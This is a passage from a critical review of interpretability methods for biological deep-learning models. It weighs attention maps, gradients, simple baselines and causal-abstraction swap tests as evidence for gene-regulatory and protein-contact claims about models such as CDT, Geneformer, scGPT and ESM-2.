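Ota also reports that CDT-II's gradients correlate with experimental effect sizes at an average of 0.82 across the five held-out genes. This looks like better evidence than the attention maps, because gradients at least measure what the output depends on. In an earlier version of the analysis, the gradients and the attention weights correlated at only 0.27, so evidence for one wouldn't support the other.

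The effect size is the mean |log₂ fold change|. This notation suggests that Ota takes absolute values in each cell and then averages them. If so, the effect size largely measures how much a gene varies. For example, a gene whose log₂ fold change is +1 in half the cells and −1 in the other half has an average change of zero, but its average absolute change is 1, the same as for a gene that doubled in every cell. If he averages first and then takes the absolute value, this problem disappears, but the offsets from the logarithm remain, and they are also larger for more variable genes.

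Training favours larger gradients for the same genes. It minimises the squared error, and the most variable genes contribute most to that error, so following their inputs closely reduces it most. The gradient formula in an earlier version uses the same gene as input and output, although the methods describe gradients for every pair of genes. If the correlation rests on each gene's own input, it measures how strongly the model copies that gene. In either case, a correlation of 0.82 could arise between two measures of variability.

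This could also be checked by computing the same effect size in cells whose guide RNA targets nothing, where no silenced gene can affect the result. If the gradients correlated with those values at around 0.8, the published correlation would not reflect the effect of silencing. When Ota simulated a knockdown by setting a gene's expression to zero in the model's input, the correlation was only about 0.07.

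For CDT-III, Ota found that protein gradients calculated from undisturbed cells correlate at 0.939 with those from cells with *CD52* silenced. He concludes that the model can screen new drug targets without new experiments. However, both sets of gradients come from the same model, so their agreement shows only that the model responds similarly to two similar inputs, not that either set accurately describes the cell.

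The signs of the gradients also seem inconsistent. Ota defines the gradient as the change in a protein's predicted level for a small increase in *CD52* RNA. A positive gradient therefore means the protein should fall when CRISPRi silences *CD52*, but he lists proteins with positive gradients as rising. Unless he reversed the signs before listing them, the gradients have the wrong sign for FCGR2A, ICAM1 and several other proteins that rose in the experiment, and the right sign for TFRC, which he treats as the exception.

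### Two tests of DNA folding

CDT-III's comparison with DNA folding relies less on the model's accuracy. The extra contact between high-attention positions and promoters had a p-value of 0.020 in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test and 0.088 in a permutation test. The Wilcoxon test ranks genes by how far they are from no difference, then compares the ranks of those above and below that point.

The result depends on whether the ratios are analyzed on a raw or a logarithmic scale. On the raw scale, doubling contact puts the ratio 1 above the neutral value of 1, while halving it puts the ratio only 0.5 below, so increases count for more than equally strong decreases. Subtracting 1 from each of the 25 published ratios and testing only for an increase gives a p-value of about 0.02. On a logarithmic scale, where doubling and halving are equally far from neutral, the same test gives about 0.08, close to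 the permutation result, and the average excess shrinks from 30% to 16%.

The folding data are therefore weak evidence for a link with attention, and the positions' distance from the promoter weakens that evidence further. Ota deserves credit for publishing all 25 ratios and calling the permutation result marginal, but the paper's main text relies on the 0.020 figure.

### How simple rules compare with deep models

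Researchers have had good reason to insist on simple baselines in this field. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep models with deliberately crude rules. In one test, the models learned from cells in which researchers had activated single genes and some pairs of genes, and then predicted the effects of new pairs. The "additive" rule just summed the two single-gene effects:

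predicted change for A and B together = change for A + change for B

All seven models had substantially larger errors than this rule, which had never seen a pair.

The simplest baseline for predicting the effect of silencing a single gene not silenced in the training data was the average expression over all the training perturbations, whichever gene was silenced. A slightly more complex baseline represented each measured gene and each silenced gene by ten numbers and fitted a linear relation between them. No deep model consistently beat either baseline, and the predictions of several models hardly changed from one perturbation to another. The best model was a linear one that had learned its representation of the silenced genes from experiments in another cell line. This result supports Ota's decision to train on interventions, but not his case for attention layers.

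*Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2025) examined why the average of the perturbed cells predicts so well. In one data set from retinal cells, 46% of perturbed cells were in the resting and growth phase of the cell cycle, against 25% of undisturbed cells. Because of this shift, a model can predict part of the response to silencing any gene without knowing anything about that gene. Across ten data sets, the average correlated best with the measured changes for unseen single genes. Ota uses essentially the same score for his averaged results. The shift in the cell cycle was much smaller in K562 cells, so its size in his data remains to be measured.

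Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, likewise found that a simple method outperformed the leading deep models. The dispute has since shifted to which score to use. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* tested 13 scores on 14 data sets, using positive and negative controls to check whether each score could distinguish good predictions from uninformative ones. On the scores that passed, deep models beat the average and linear baselines. But the correlation of changes relative to undisturbed cells often did badly in these checks. Researchers on both sides of the dispute therefore agree that Ota's type of score can be misleading.

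*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 data sets. Correlations between predicted and measured absolute expression exceeded 0.95 for most data sets and barely separated the methods, because a cell with one gene silenced still resembles an undisturbed cell. PerturbNet was the best at identifying which genes changed, but no method reliably predicted responses in new cell types. According to the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, whether large pretrained models beat simple baselines is still an open question.

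These results don't apply directly to CDT-II's scores, because CDT-II has an easier task. The other models generally predict the effect of silencing a gene from undisturbed cells, while CDT-II receives data from cells in which the gene has already been silenced. Ota argues that comparing accuracy would be ill-posed, since no other method has the same inputs and output. That is a fair objection to ranking CDT-II against other published models, but he could still compare it with the copying rule and the list of averages, which can use exactly the same inputs and targets. He could also give CDT-II the expression of undisturbed cells together with the DNA around the gene to be silenced, which would remove the answer from the input.

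Even a model that passed this harder test might not have identified causes. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) describes ExPert, a benchmark that tests whether models can work backward from an observed change to the perturbation that caused it, in a cell line they had not trained on. Three models designed to predict the effects of perturbations, including scGPT, did little better than chance.

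## Whether attention finds gene regulation better than simple statistics

The benchmarks at the end of the previous section scored models on their predictions, but even a model that predicts poorly could have attention weights that mark real regulatory links. *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested the weights themselves. It compared attention in two widely used single-cell models, scGPT and Geneformer, with simple statistics that don't require a neural network.

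### Two models and two questions

Geneformer was trained on about 30 million cells and receives each cell as a list of genes ranked by expression. scGPT, which supplied the RNA vectors for CDT-I, gives each gene its own token. In both models, self-attention updates each gene's representation using the other genes, so every layer produces a weight for each ordered pair of genes. The papers that introduced the models present these weights as a way to infer which genes regulate which, and other researchers have used them this way.

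Kendiukhov worked mainly with a version of Geneformer that has 18 layers of 18 heads. He averaged the weights over the heads in a layer and over 2,000 undisturbed K562 cells, which gave one score per layer for every pair of genes. He then asked two questions about the scores:

- Do high scores pick out regulatory links that biologists already know? His main reference is TRRUST, a catalogue of transcription factors and their target genes.
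- When CRISPR changes the activity of one gene, do that gene's scores pick out the other genes whose expression changes?

He measures success on both by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case (say, a gene that changed) has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two genes that changed have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three that did not change have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a changed gene with an unchanged one, and the changed gene has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A score unrelated to the outcome has an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

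### Predicting which genes respond

For the second question, Kendiukhov used CRISPRi screens of K562 cells (more than 640,000 of them) and of RPE1 cells, a line from the human retina. He compared attention with the correlation between two genes' expression and with three gene-level statistics: the mean and variance of a gene's expression, and its dropout rate (the share of cells in which the measurement fails to detect it).

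| Score | K562 cells | RPE1 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation between the two genes | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance of the responding gene | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Three gene-level statistics combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change in the combined score when attention is added | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

The K562 attention score comes from layer 13, which Kendiukhov had chosen beforehand because it recovered known links best in brain tissue. Layer 15, the best layer for this task, scored 0.743, still far below the score for variance.

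Variance performs best even though it gives the same ranking of genes whichever gene CRISPRi silences, and so contains no information about what the silenced gene regulates. It does well because some genes are much more likely than others to count as changed in any experiment.

A fixed ranking could beat attention even if attention held extra information about specific pairs. To check, Kendiukhov trained a classifier on the three gene-level statistics, with and without attention, using 559,720 pairs, each pairing a silenced gene with a gene that might respond. Adding attention did not improve the classifier's performance, even on genes absent from its training data, and it helped very little when he used a more flexible classifier. The largest gain on any measure was 0.009.

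Kendiukhov then compared each gene that changed with unchanged genes of similar mean, variance and dropout. Attention still scored 0.609, but again did not improve on the gene-level statistics. The matching was probably loose, because with perfect matching the gene-level statistics would have scored about 0.5 and attention should have helped. He looked for five unchanged genes per changed one, so changed genes should have made up a sixth of the set. They made up 26.5%, which suggests that many changed genes shared the same matches.

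A cleaner comparison would hold the responding gene fixed and vary the silenced one. For example, it could test whether genes whose silencing changes *JUN* have higher attention scores with *JUN* than genes whose silencing doesn't. *JUN*'s variance would score exactly 0.5 as a predictor because it is the same in every case, so any higher score from attention would have to come from information about the pair.

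### Attention against correlation

Attention and correlation did equally well when genes were silenced in K562 cells, but not in Kendiukhov's other experiments. In RPE1 cells, attention did better over 1,251 perturbations. In K562 cells treated with CRISPRa, which activates genes instead of silencing them, attention scored 0.55 and correlation 0.65 over 77 perturbations. He also tested nerve cells and T cells, but seven perturbations each is too few to conclude much.

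The RPE1 result depends on the choice of layer and genes. The supplement to an earlier version of the study, Kendiukhov's *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), gives attention a lead of 0.090 at layer 15 but only 0.036 at layer 13, the layer he had chosen in advance. For 418 of the silenced genes, correlation was ahead by 0.024 when he scored 3,309 possible responders, but attention was ahead by 0.168 when he scored only the 2,000 most variable ones.

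Attention adds almost nothing once the gene-level statistics are included, so Kendiukhov concludes that it does better in RPE1 cells because it is a closer proxy for those statistics. The 0.747 would have looked like a success for attention if the paper had reported only the comparison with correlation.

### Could the test have found a signal?

A test can find nothing because it is too weak, so Kendiukhov simulated a screen in which he knew the targets. It had 300 genes, including 20 transcription factors with six to eight direct targets each. He standardised each gene's expression so that variance could not be used to identify the targets. In this simulation, adding pairwise scores to the gene-level statistics raised the AUROC by 0.45 to 0.52, even in a version with weak direct effects and strong indirect ones. When he shuffled the targets, the change was between −0.04 and +0.06.

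The simulation rules out a major fault in the method, but it is a much easier case than the real one. Because variance is made uninformative in the simulation, the gene-level statistics score only around 0.5, and pairwise scores could improve on them by about 0.5. In real K562 cells the statistics already reach 0.895, so the most that pairwise scores could add is 0.105. A harder simulation would keep the realistic differences in variance and add a weak pairwise signal.

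### Removing the heads that match known regulation

An average over heads might hide a few that track regulation. Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well each recovers the links in TRRUST. He then set the output of some heads to zero and measured how well attention still predicted the responding genes in K562 cells.

| Heads removed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| The 5 that best match TRRUST | 0.704 |
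| The 20 that best match TRRUST | 0.703 |
| The 50 that best match TRRUST | 0.701 |
| 20 chosen at random | 0.697 |

Removing the best 50 heads made no significant difference, while removing 20 random heads did (p < 10⁻⁸). Kendiukhov infers that the "regulatory" heads matter less causally than random ones, and that the network spreads the relevant information over many heads.

I would not put much weight on the contrast with random heads.

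The drop is only 0.007, and according to the earlier version's supplement, removing 50 random heads had no significant effect. The result for 20 may depend on which heads were drawn.

The order of the layers could also produce this pattern. The starting score of 0.704 is the score of layer 13. A transformer computes its layers in order, so if Kendiukhov read the scores from layer 13 throughout, changes to later layers could not affect them. This would explain why the score stayed at exactly 0.704 when he removed all 18 heads in layer 14, and when he switched off the feed-forward step, which follows attention within each layer, in layers 13 to 15. Switching off the same step in layer 8 lowered the score. Known links show up most clearly in the late layers, so many of the top-ranked heads are probably there, where removing them may have had no way to change the score. Random heads come from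 all layers, so some of them would be early enough to affect it.

The experiment also measures how well the attention map predicts, rather than Geneformer's own output. Kendiukhov checked the output separately to make sure his interventions had an effect. Interfering with the top-ranked heads, which match known regulation, changed the output 23 times as much as interfering with the same number of random heads, perhaps because the top-ranked heads are closer to the output.

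He repeated the removal in scGPT, which has 96 heads, and this time measured the recovery of known links in cells from three tissues.

| Tissue | AUROC with all heads | Change after removing the 20 best heads | Change after removing 20 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immune | 0.799 | −0.039 | −0.063 ± 0.041 |
| Kidney | 0.795 | −0.046 | −0.077 ± 0.054 |
| Brain | 0.781 | −0.101 | −0.067 ± 0.045 |

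Here, removing the best heads did cause harm, but only about as much as removing random ones. The harm from removing random heads varied so much between draws that the test could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. The results are compatible with Kendiukhov's view that the information is spread out, but they don't establish it.

He also tried a score that uses the value vectors, which raw attention weights ignore. It measured the similarity between the mixtures of values that two genes receive. This did much worse than raw attention in that analysis, with a best-layer result of 0.587 against 0.787. But two genes can receive similar mixtures even if neither draws on the other, so this doesn't test the contribution measure that Cunningham and Cirone found to work best in language models.

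### Recovering known regulatory links

Attention did better on the first question. In K562 cells, layer 15 recovered the links in TRRUST with an AUROC of 0.750, against 0.649 for correlation. Recovery of known regulation tends to rise with depth, while the first layer best matches a database of protein interactions (0.640). Nobody designed the layers to differ this way, and Geneformer's input contains no information about which proteins interact.

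When Kendiukhov controlled for the correlation between the two genes, 97% of attention's association with TRRUST remained, so the signal is more than co-expression. But in another analysis, he removed what each gene's own expression statistics could explain, and attention's score fell from 0.66 to 0.54, a loss of about 76% of its advantage over chance. Correlation lost about 9% of its advantage. Much of attention's success therefore seems to come from which genes are involved rather than how they are paired.

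A few well-studied transcription factors account for many of the catalogue's entries, so a method that gave a high score to every pair containing one of them would score well against the catalogue without identifying a single target. When Kendiukhov shuffled the catalogue while keeping each gene's number of links, attention still scored 0.63.

One of his tests avoids most of this problem by checking, for one transcription factor at a time, whether its known targets score higher than other genes. For the nine factors with at least four usable targets each, the average AUROC was 0.654 in layer 13 and 0.672 in layer 17, and all nine factors were above 0.5. This is the study's best evidence that attention contains information about specific links, but it is modest. In RPE1 cells, the average over 54 factors was only 0.559, which he describes as near chance.

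Kendiukhov proposes a way to recover more links between genes. Averaging over all cells lowers the score of a link that is active in only one cell type. For example, a link that scores 0.6 in a tenth of the cells and zero in the rest averages 0.06. His method, Cell-State Stratified Interpretability, groups cells with similar states, scores each pair of genes within each group, and usually keeps the highest score. He reports that this improves the recovery of known links by a factor of up to 1.85, and that grouping cells at random gives no such benefit.

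The study's main text attributes this figure to brain tissue, but in the supplement to the earlier version, 1.85 is the result for simulated data with six cell states, where the F1 score rose from 0.486 to 0.900. On Geneformer's attention in 497 brain cells, grouping raised the AUROC by at most 0.060, in a layer that had started near chance, and made no difference in layer 13, the best one. As published, the method also computes correlations within each group, so part of the benefit may not come from attention. Grouping cells is sensible when they are mixed, but these results don't show that it nearly doubles what one can read from attention.

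### Why the two questions can have different answers

A transcription factor may bind near a gene and increase its transcription, while a second factor compensates whenever the first is missing. The link is real and belongs in TRRUST, but silencing the first factor hardly changes the gene's expression. Silencing it may greatly change the expression of other genes whose DNA it never binds, because they depend on something it affects. On Woodward's definition the factor is a cause of those changes, but TRRUST would not list those genes as its targets.

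Genes also differ in how easily a change in their expression can be detected. Kendiukhov counts a gene as changed only if the shift is large enough and statistically significant. If the method finds a gene's RNA in one cell out of fifty, its expression could halve undetected. He says the outcome of a screen depends heavily on such differences between genes, which gene-level statistics capture well.

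So variance can beat attention on the second question without explaining regulation, even if attention contains information about direct links. Kendiukhov accordingly limits his negative conclusion to the prediction of responding genes. The title of the earlier version made the broader claim that attention captures co-expression. His own 97% figure contradicts that claim, and the journal version dropped it.

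But the distinction doesn't justify reading attention weights as causal mechanism. The weights add nothing to the simple statistics for predicting what happens when a gene is silenced. They rank direct targets somewhat better than chance, and a researcher would still have to test each candidate.

### Interactions planted in DNA sequences

Catalogues are incomplete, so a high score for an unlisted pair could be an error or a discovery. Jabeen and Ben-Hur (2026), in *A comprehensive evaluation of self-attention for detecting regulatory feature interactions*, avoided this problem by creating DNA sequences with known interactions. They studied transcription factors that work in pairs. Each factor recognises a short DNA pattern called a motif, and the researchers inserted motifs into random sequences of 300 bases. In half of the sequences, interacting motifs were 8 to 15 bases apart. In the other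 half, any motifs were at least 40 bases apart. The researchers then trained a network to distinguish the two kinds of sequence.

The model's first layer scans the DNA for patterns, and a self-attention layer relates the positions where the first layer finds them. Jabeen and Ben-Hur collected the large attention weights, tested whether they were higher than in the sequences without interactions, and matched the patterns to known motifs. This gave them a list of interacting factors to compare with the true list.

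On data with 25 factors and 60 interacting pairs, the basic network had an F1 score of 0.33. F1 combines precision (the share of listed pairs that are real) with recall (the share of real pairs that the list contains):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

There are 300 possible pairs of 25 factors. Someone who knew the factors and listed every pair would have a precision of 60/300 = 0.2 and a recall of 1, which also gives an F1 of 0.33. The network had to find the factors as well, which is harder, and a short list with higher precision is more useful than a list of every pair. Still, 0.33 is low for a simulation in which only the interactions define the two classes.

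The researchers improved the lists by penalizing widely spread attention during training. The penalty for each row of weights is proportional to the row's entropy, −Σ a log a. Four equal weights of 0.25 have an entropy of 1.39, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17. The penalty removed many false pairs and reduced accuracy only slightly in the simulations.

Two of their other results bear on the earlier dispute over attention. Raw attention weights did about as well as a gradient-based measure of each weight's influence on the output. Adding a recurrent layer, which mixes information between positions, before the attention layer raised the F1 score slightly, to 0.36. In the 2019 experiments on text, attention agreed less with other measures of importance when the model mixed information this way.

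Deeper networks classified the sequences more accurately but gave slightly worse lists of interactions. Fixing the first layer's patterns to known motifs improved the lists but made classification less accurate. This second result supports part of Ota's case, because building in correct domain knowledge improved the interactions read from attention. Both results count against using a network's accuracy as a sign that its attention has been read correctly.

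The researchers had no list of the true interactions in real DNA, so they could mostly only count the ones they found. The penalty increased that number in human promoters, which could mean more discoveries or more mistakes. It also came with a drop in accuracy from 0.82 to 0.79 for the basic network. A few of the pairs appear in a database of proteins that bind each other.

### Contacts in folded proteins

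The clearest success for attention in biology concerns the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds, so amino acids far apart in the chain can end up side by side. Protein language models learn to fill in missing amino acids without any data on folded structures. Even so, *BERTology Meets Biology* (2020) reports an attention head that places 63.2% of its attention on pairs of amino acids in contact, although only 1.3% of all pairs are in contact.

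Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, turned this into a simple method. He ranked the attention heads of several models using ten proteins of known structure, then averaged the attention of the best few. The main alternative replaces each amino acid in turn with the 19 others and records how the model's predictions change elsewhere in the chain. For ESM-2, averaging the heads was nine percentage points more precise at finding contacts, and it needed one run of the model instead of thousands for a typical protein.

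He made that comparison on 29 proteins that became public after the model's training data and did not closely resemble anything in a large sequence database. Both methods were 30 to 36 points less precise on these than on a standard benchmark. The newer proteins may be harder, which could explain some of the difference, but part of the earlier success probably came from proteins much like those in the training data. In two models that read the chain in only one direction, the signal largely disappeared.

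Evolution makes contacts between amino acids detectable in protein sequences. Suppose a positively charged amino acid sits next to a negatively charged one and their attraction holds the fold together. A mutation that reverses one charge destabilises the protein unless a second mutation reverses the other. The two positions therefore change together across thousands of related proteins, so a model can better predict a missing amino acid at one position by using the amino acid at the other.

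The models do not seem to compute contacts from these paired changes alone. Batra and Keluskar (2026) tested this in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling* by renaming the amino acids consistently, as in a substitution cipher. Positions that changed together still do after the renaming, so a classical method that uses only those statistics finds exactly the same contacts. ESM-2 kept an average of 1.5% of its predicted contacts. When they exchanged only chemically similar amino acids, it kept 65.5%.

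The test is harder on ESM-2 than on the classical method, because the classical method is fitted afresh to the renamed sequences, while ESM-2 still has what it learned under the old names. A model that had memorised how particular amino acids change together would also fail. MSA Transformer, which receives the related sequences as input just as the classical method does, kept 14.7%, but it had also learned under the old names. The experiment does rule out that these models use the paired changes alone. A contact map can therefore be accurate even when researchers are unsure how the model produced it.

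### Why contacts are easier than causes

If amino acid A touches B, then B touches A, so a method can find contacts without working out which one acts on the other. In gene regulation, much of what researchers want to know is which gene acts on which, and two genes that vary together may not influence each other at all.

The training task is also unusually well suited to finding protein contacts. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein constrain each other, so the best clue to a missing one is often an amino acid it touches. To fill in a missing gene, however, a model can use any gene that rises and falls with it. If one transcription factor drives fifty genes, each of the fifty predicts the others, and in undisturbed cells the factor itself need not be the best predictor. Its RNA may even be a poor predictor, as it was for the regulators in the T cell network.

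Finally, researchers can check protein contacts thoroughly. An experimentally determined structure shows whether each pair of residues in a protein is in contact, and the fold is largely the same wherever the protein occurs. This is how Thorstenson could pick out good heads with only ten examples. No one knows all the regulatory links in any cell type, and links found in K562 cells may be absent in others.

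### What carries over to CDT

Kendiukhov's results come from models that learned from unperturbed cells and had no layer reserved for regulation. CDT differs in both respects. He recommends training on perturbation data and adding regulatory structure, so Ota could fairly say that CDT is the kind of model Kendiukhov calls for. Fan, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *From descriptive to generative*, warn against reading attention weights directly as regulatory relationships, but add that what the weights mean depends on the architecture and on independent validation.

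The gene-level baselines still apply to CDT-II because they concern the experiments, not the model, and CDT-II also uses CRISPRi in K562 cells. Ota compared the top 100 genes in *GFI1B*'s attention row only with random lists. Comparing them with the 100 most variable genes in undisturbed cells would be more informative. If the variable genes included about as many of the strongest responders, the 6.6-fold enrichment would not be evidence that the row contains information specific to *GFI1B*.

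A second check, which needs no new data, would be to compare the top 100 genes in *CD52*'s row of the same map with the genes that respond to *GFI1B*. A row that reflects regulation should match its own gene's experiment clearly better than another gene's.

Ota's papers don't report either comparison or test whether attention adds anything to gene-level statistics. They also contain no test with planted answers like Jabeen and Ben-Hur's, though one would be straightforward to build. One could start with real Enformer vectors, choose a DNA position to control each of several genes, simulate the effects of silencing it, train CDT-II on the result and check whether the largest weights fall on the chosen positions. Including some genes that vary a lot but respond to nothing would show whether variability alone can look like regulation in the attention map.

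The databases that Kendiukhov used could also test the labels on CDT's layers. Ota labels CDT-III's RNA self-attention layer as gene co-regulation and its protein self-attention layer as protein co-regulation. If the labels are right, each layer's attention map should match the corresponding kind of database better than the other map does, after allowing for how often each gene or protein appears in the database. Geneformer's layers show some such specialisation without any labels, so to support the labels, CDT-III would need to show more of it than a model of similar size with no biological layout.

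## Tests that change the model or the cell

Researchers can use databases to show that an attention map looks right. To find out whether the model relies on what the map shows, they have to change something inside the model and see what happens to the output. Testing whether the cell relies on it requires changing the cell. Changing the model is much easier because, despite Grimsley and colleagues' objection, anyone with the trained weights can set an internal value and run the rest of the computation as before.

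### Swapping part of the model's state

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues test whether a network computes its answers the way a proposed mechanism would. They write the mechanism as a small causal model and specify which part of the network should hold each of its variables. They then perform interchange interventions, in which they run the network on two inputs, copy the state of one part from the second run into the first, and let the first run finish. If the output changes as the causal model predicts for every variable and every pair of inputs, the model is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that correctly predicts the effects of interventions.

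Their first example is a network that adds three numbers, perhaps by storing the sum of the first two and then adding the third. For 1, 2 and 3 it outputs 6. If the network does work this way, and researchers replace the stored sum with the one from 4, 5 and 6, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

The same test works for a chain from DNA to RNA to protein. Let D be the activity of an enhancer, R the amount of RNA and P the amount of protein, and suppose the mechanism is

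R = 2D  
P = 3R

An activity of D = 1 gives 2 units of RNA (R) and 6 of protein, and D = 4 gives 8 and 24. If we run the network with D = 1 but insert the RNA state from the run with D = 4, the output should be 24, because in the mechanism protein depends on DNA only through RNA. The table shows three networks that all compute R correctly.

| How the network computes P | Output for D = 1 | Output for D = 4 | Output for D = 1 with the RNA state from D = 4 |
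|---|---|---|---|
| 3R (no bypass) | 6 | 24 | 24 |
| R + 4D (partial bypass) | 6 | 24 | 12 |
| 6D (complete bypass) | 6 | 24 | 6 |

The three networks make the same prediction for every value of D, so no test of accuracy could distinguish them, but the swap can. In the second network, the swap raises the output by 6. It would raise it by 18 if all of DNA's effect passed through RNA, so only a third of the effect does.

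CDT has bypasses of this kind. Researchers could swap the output of the DNA-to-RNA layer between two DNA windows, leave the direct DNA route unchanged, and measure how much of the difference between the two predictions the swap transfers. To test the attention weights, they would swap only the weights and keep each window's values. If the prediction hardly changed, the attention map would not show what drives it.

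*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) also describes a three-step network as a chain of equations, and treats setting a neuron to zero as another intervention on those equations. Kendiukhov's removal of attention heads was this cruder kind of intervention. Removal can show that a part matters, but a swap also tests what the part represents.

Geiger and colleagues used swaps to study how two networks judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. BERT was right on 88% of the test examples and a recurrent network on 46%. For almost every step of the logical procedure behind the task, BERT responded to swaps as the procedure predicts on a substantial subset of examples. The subsets were much smaller for the recurrent network. The researchers also trained probes, classifiers that try to read a piece of information from a network's internal vectors. Probes could detect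 the relation between two noun phrases in nearly every location tested, but swaps revealed only a few locations where BERT used it. Likewise, a probe might easily detect CTCF sites from CDT-II's DNA vectors even if that information has little effect on the model's predictions.

### Training the network to pass

Ota relies on the layout to give each layer its role. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) makes the swaps part of training. The causal model supplies the correct output for each swap, and training adjusts the network to match that output. The paper proves that if the error on all swaps reaches zero, the causal model is an abstraction of the network.

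Their smallest example should answer "true" only if both of its inputs are true. It has one hidden unit for each input:

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂  
h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1, which is correct for all four inputs. Inserting h₁ from a run with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 into a run with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 makes both units stand for "true", but their sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network outputs "false". It fails 6 of the 32 possible swaps because each unit holds a little of the other's input and the network needs both contributions. A single training step on one swap corrected all six failures.

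Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, note that this training never swaps the parts of a network that have no counterpart in the causal model. Suppose the protein network computes P = 3R + 4D − 4D, with the last two terms on separate routes. Swapping R gives the right answer because the extra terms cancel. But with R = 2, changing D from 1 to 4 on the first extra route alone raises the output from 6 to 18. Gupta and colleagues therefore use a strict version of the training that also swaps these parts and penalises any change in the output. In their experiments, some of these parts had large effects after ordinary swap training and much smaller ones after the strict version. For CDT, the strict version would penalise any influence of DNA through the direct route.

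In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, Esponera and Cinà (2025) trained the same domain-shaped network with and without swaps, which makes their study the closest comparison to CDT. The network has one module for each of the 13 variables in a simulator of glucose and insulin in people with type 1 diabetes, and the modules are connected as in the simulator. Swap training lowered the average prediction error at all four times after a meal, with mean squared error falling by about 96 (mg/dL)² at one hour and 128 (mg/dL)² at two hours. However, the results for the two kinds of training overlapped, and with only 30 simulated test patients, the researchers did not test for significance.

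The layout alone did not make the modules behave like the simulator's variables, since swap training improved the match. But to use the method, the researchers had to remove two feedback loops from the simulator, which noticeably changed its glucose levels. When they used the original simulator, none of their networks improved on every measure at every time. They also warn that training will impose any error in the causal model on the network. No one has a comparable simulator for CDT-II's 2,361 genes, so swap training could at present enforce only the few regulatory links that biologists already know.

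### When several mechanisms pass

More than one mechanism can pass these tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough that they could check nearly every possible explanation. They found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly by themselves, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. They also started with two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network's units that passed every swap, with at least one for each algorithm.

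They repeated the search on other small networks, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match of this kind. The number of explanations grew with network size and fell as networks learned more tasks at once, up to about four tasks. CDT-II predicts thousands of values, which may leave it with fewer possible explanations than an XOR network, but its roughly 21 million parameters may allow more.

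A variable may be spread over many units, so researchers often translate a layer's state into new coordinates, swap one coordinate and translate back, an operation that *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines formally. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the translation can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. They also tested language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The outputs after swaps still matched the algorithm's predictions 100% of the time, because the translation had learned to do the task itself. Linear translations avoid this problem, but the test then assumes that the network stores information linearly.

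Ota's approach has an advantage for a swap test. CDT's vectors are labeled by gene in advance, so researchers would not need to search for a way to match vectors to genes. A model that passed with those fixed labels would be much more convincing than one that passed after researchers had tried thousands of alternatives.

Swaps can also attribute a function to the wrong part of a model. Suppose a layer contains two numbers. The first tracks D, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 in normal use, but later layers would multiply it by 6 and add the result to the output. Neither number carries any information about D to the output. The state is (1, 0) for D = 1 and (4, 0) for D = 4. If researchers replace only the D = 1 state's component along the direction (1, 1) with that of the D = 4 state, the result is (2.5, 1.5), and the output rises by 9. They would conclude that this direction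 carries D's effect, but the swap changed the output through a route that the network never uses in normal operation.

Méloux and colleagues recount a dispute over such dormant pathways. Makelov and colleagues warned that these pathways can misrepresent the network's mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the resulting explanations still let people predict and control the network. That may satisfy someone who wants to steer a model, but it is less helpful to a biologist who wants to know which of several explanations to test in a cell.

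In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues propose matching each claim to the kind of evidence behind it. Observing a network supports claims about association, and intervening on it supports claims about the intervention's average effect. If inserting a state changes the output, the state is sufficient for that change, but the original behaviour may not depend on it, and other parts of the network might produce the same change. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They describe this as a problem of wording that does not make the findings unreliable. By their standard, an attention map without an intervention supports only a claim about association, so Ota claims too much when he calls his maps direct readouts.

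### Causal graphs from attention

Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, argue that attention can reveal causal structure without any intervention, if certain assumptions hold. They start from a linear causal model

x = Gx + u

where x holds the values of the elements, G holds the direct effects of the elements on each other, and u holds everything else. Solving for x gives

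x = (I − G)⁻¹u

where I is the identity matrix. A self-attention layer also multiplies a set of vectors by a matrix, so they interpret the attention matrix A as playing the role of (I − G)⁻¹.

Suppose gene 1 affects gene 2, gene 2 affects gene 3, and each direct effect is 0.5. Then

(I − G)⁻¹ =

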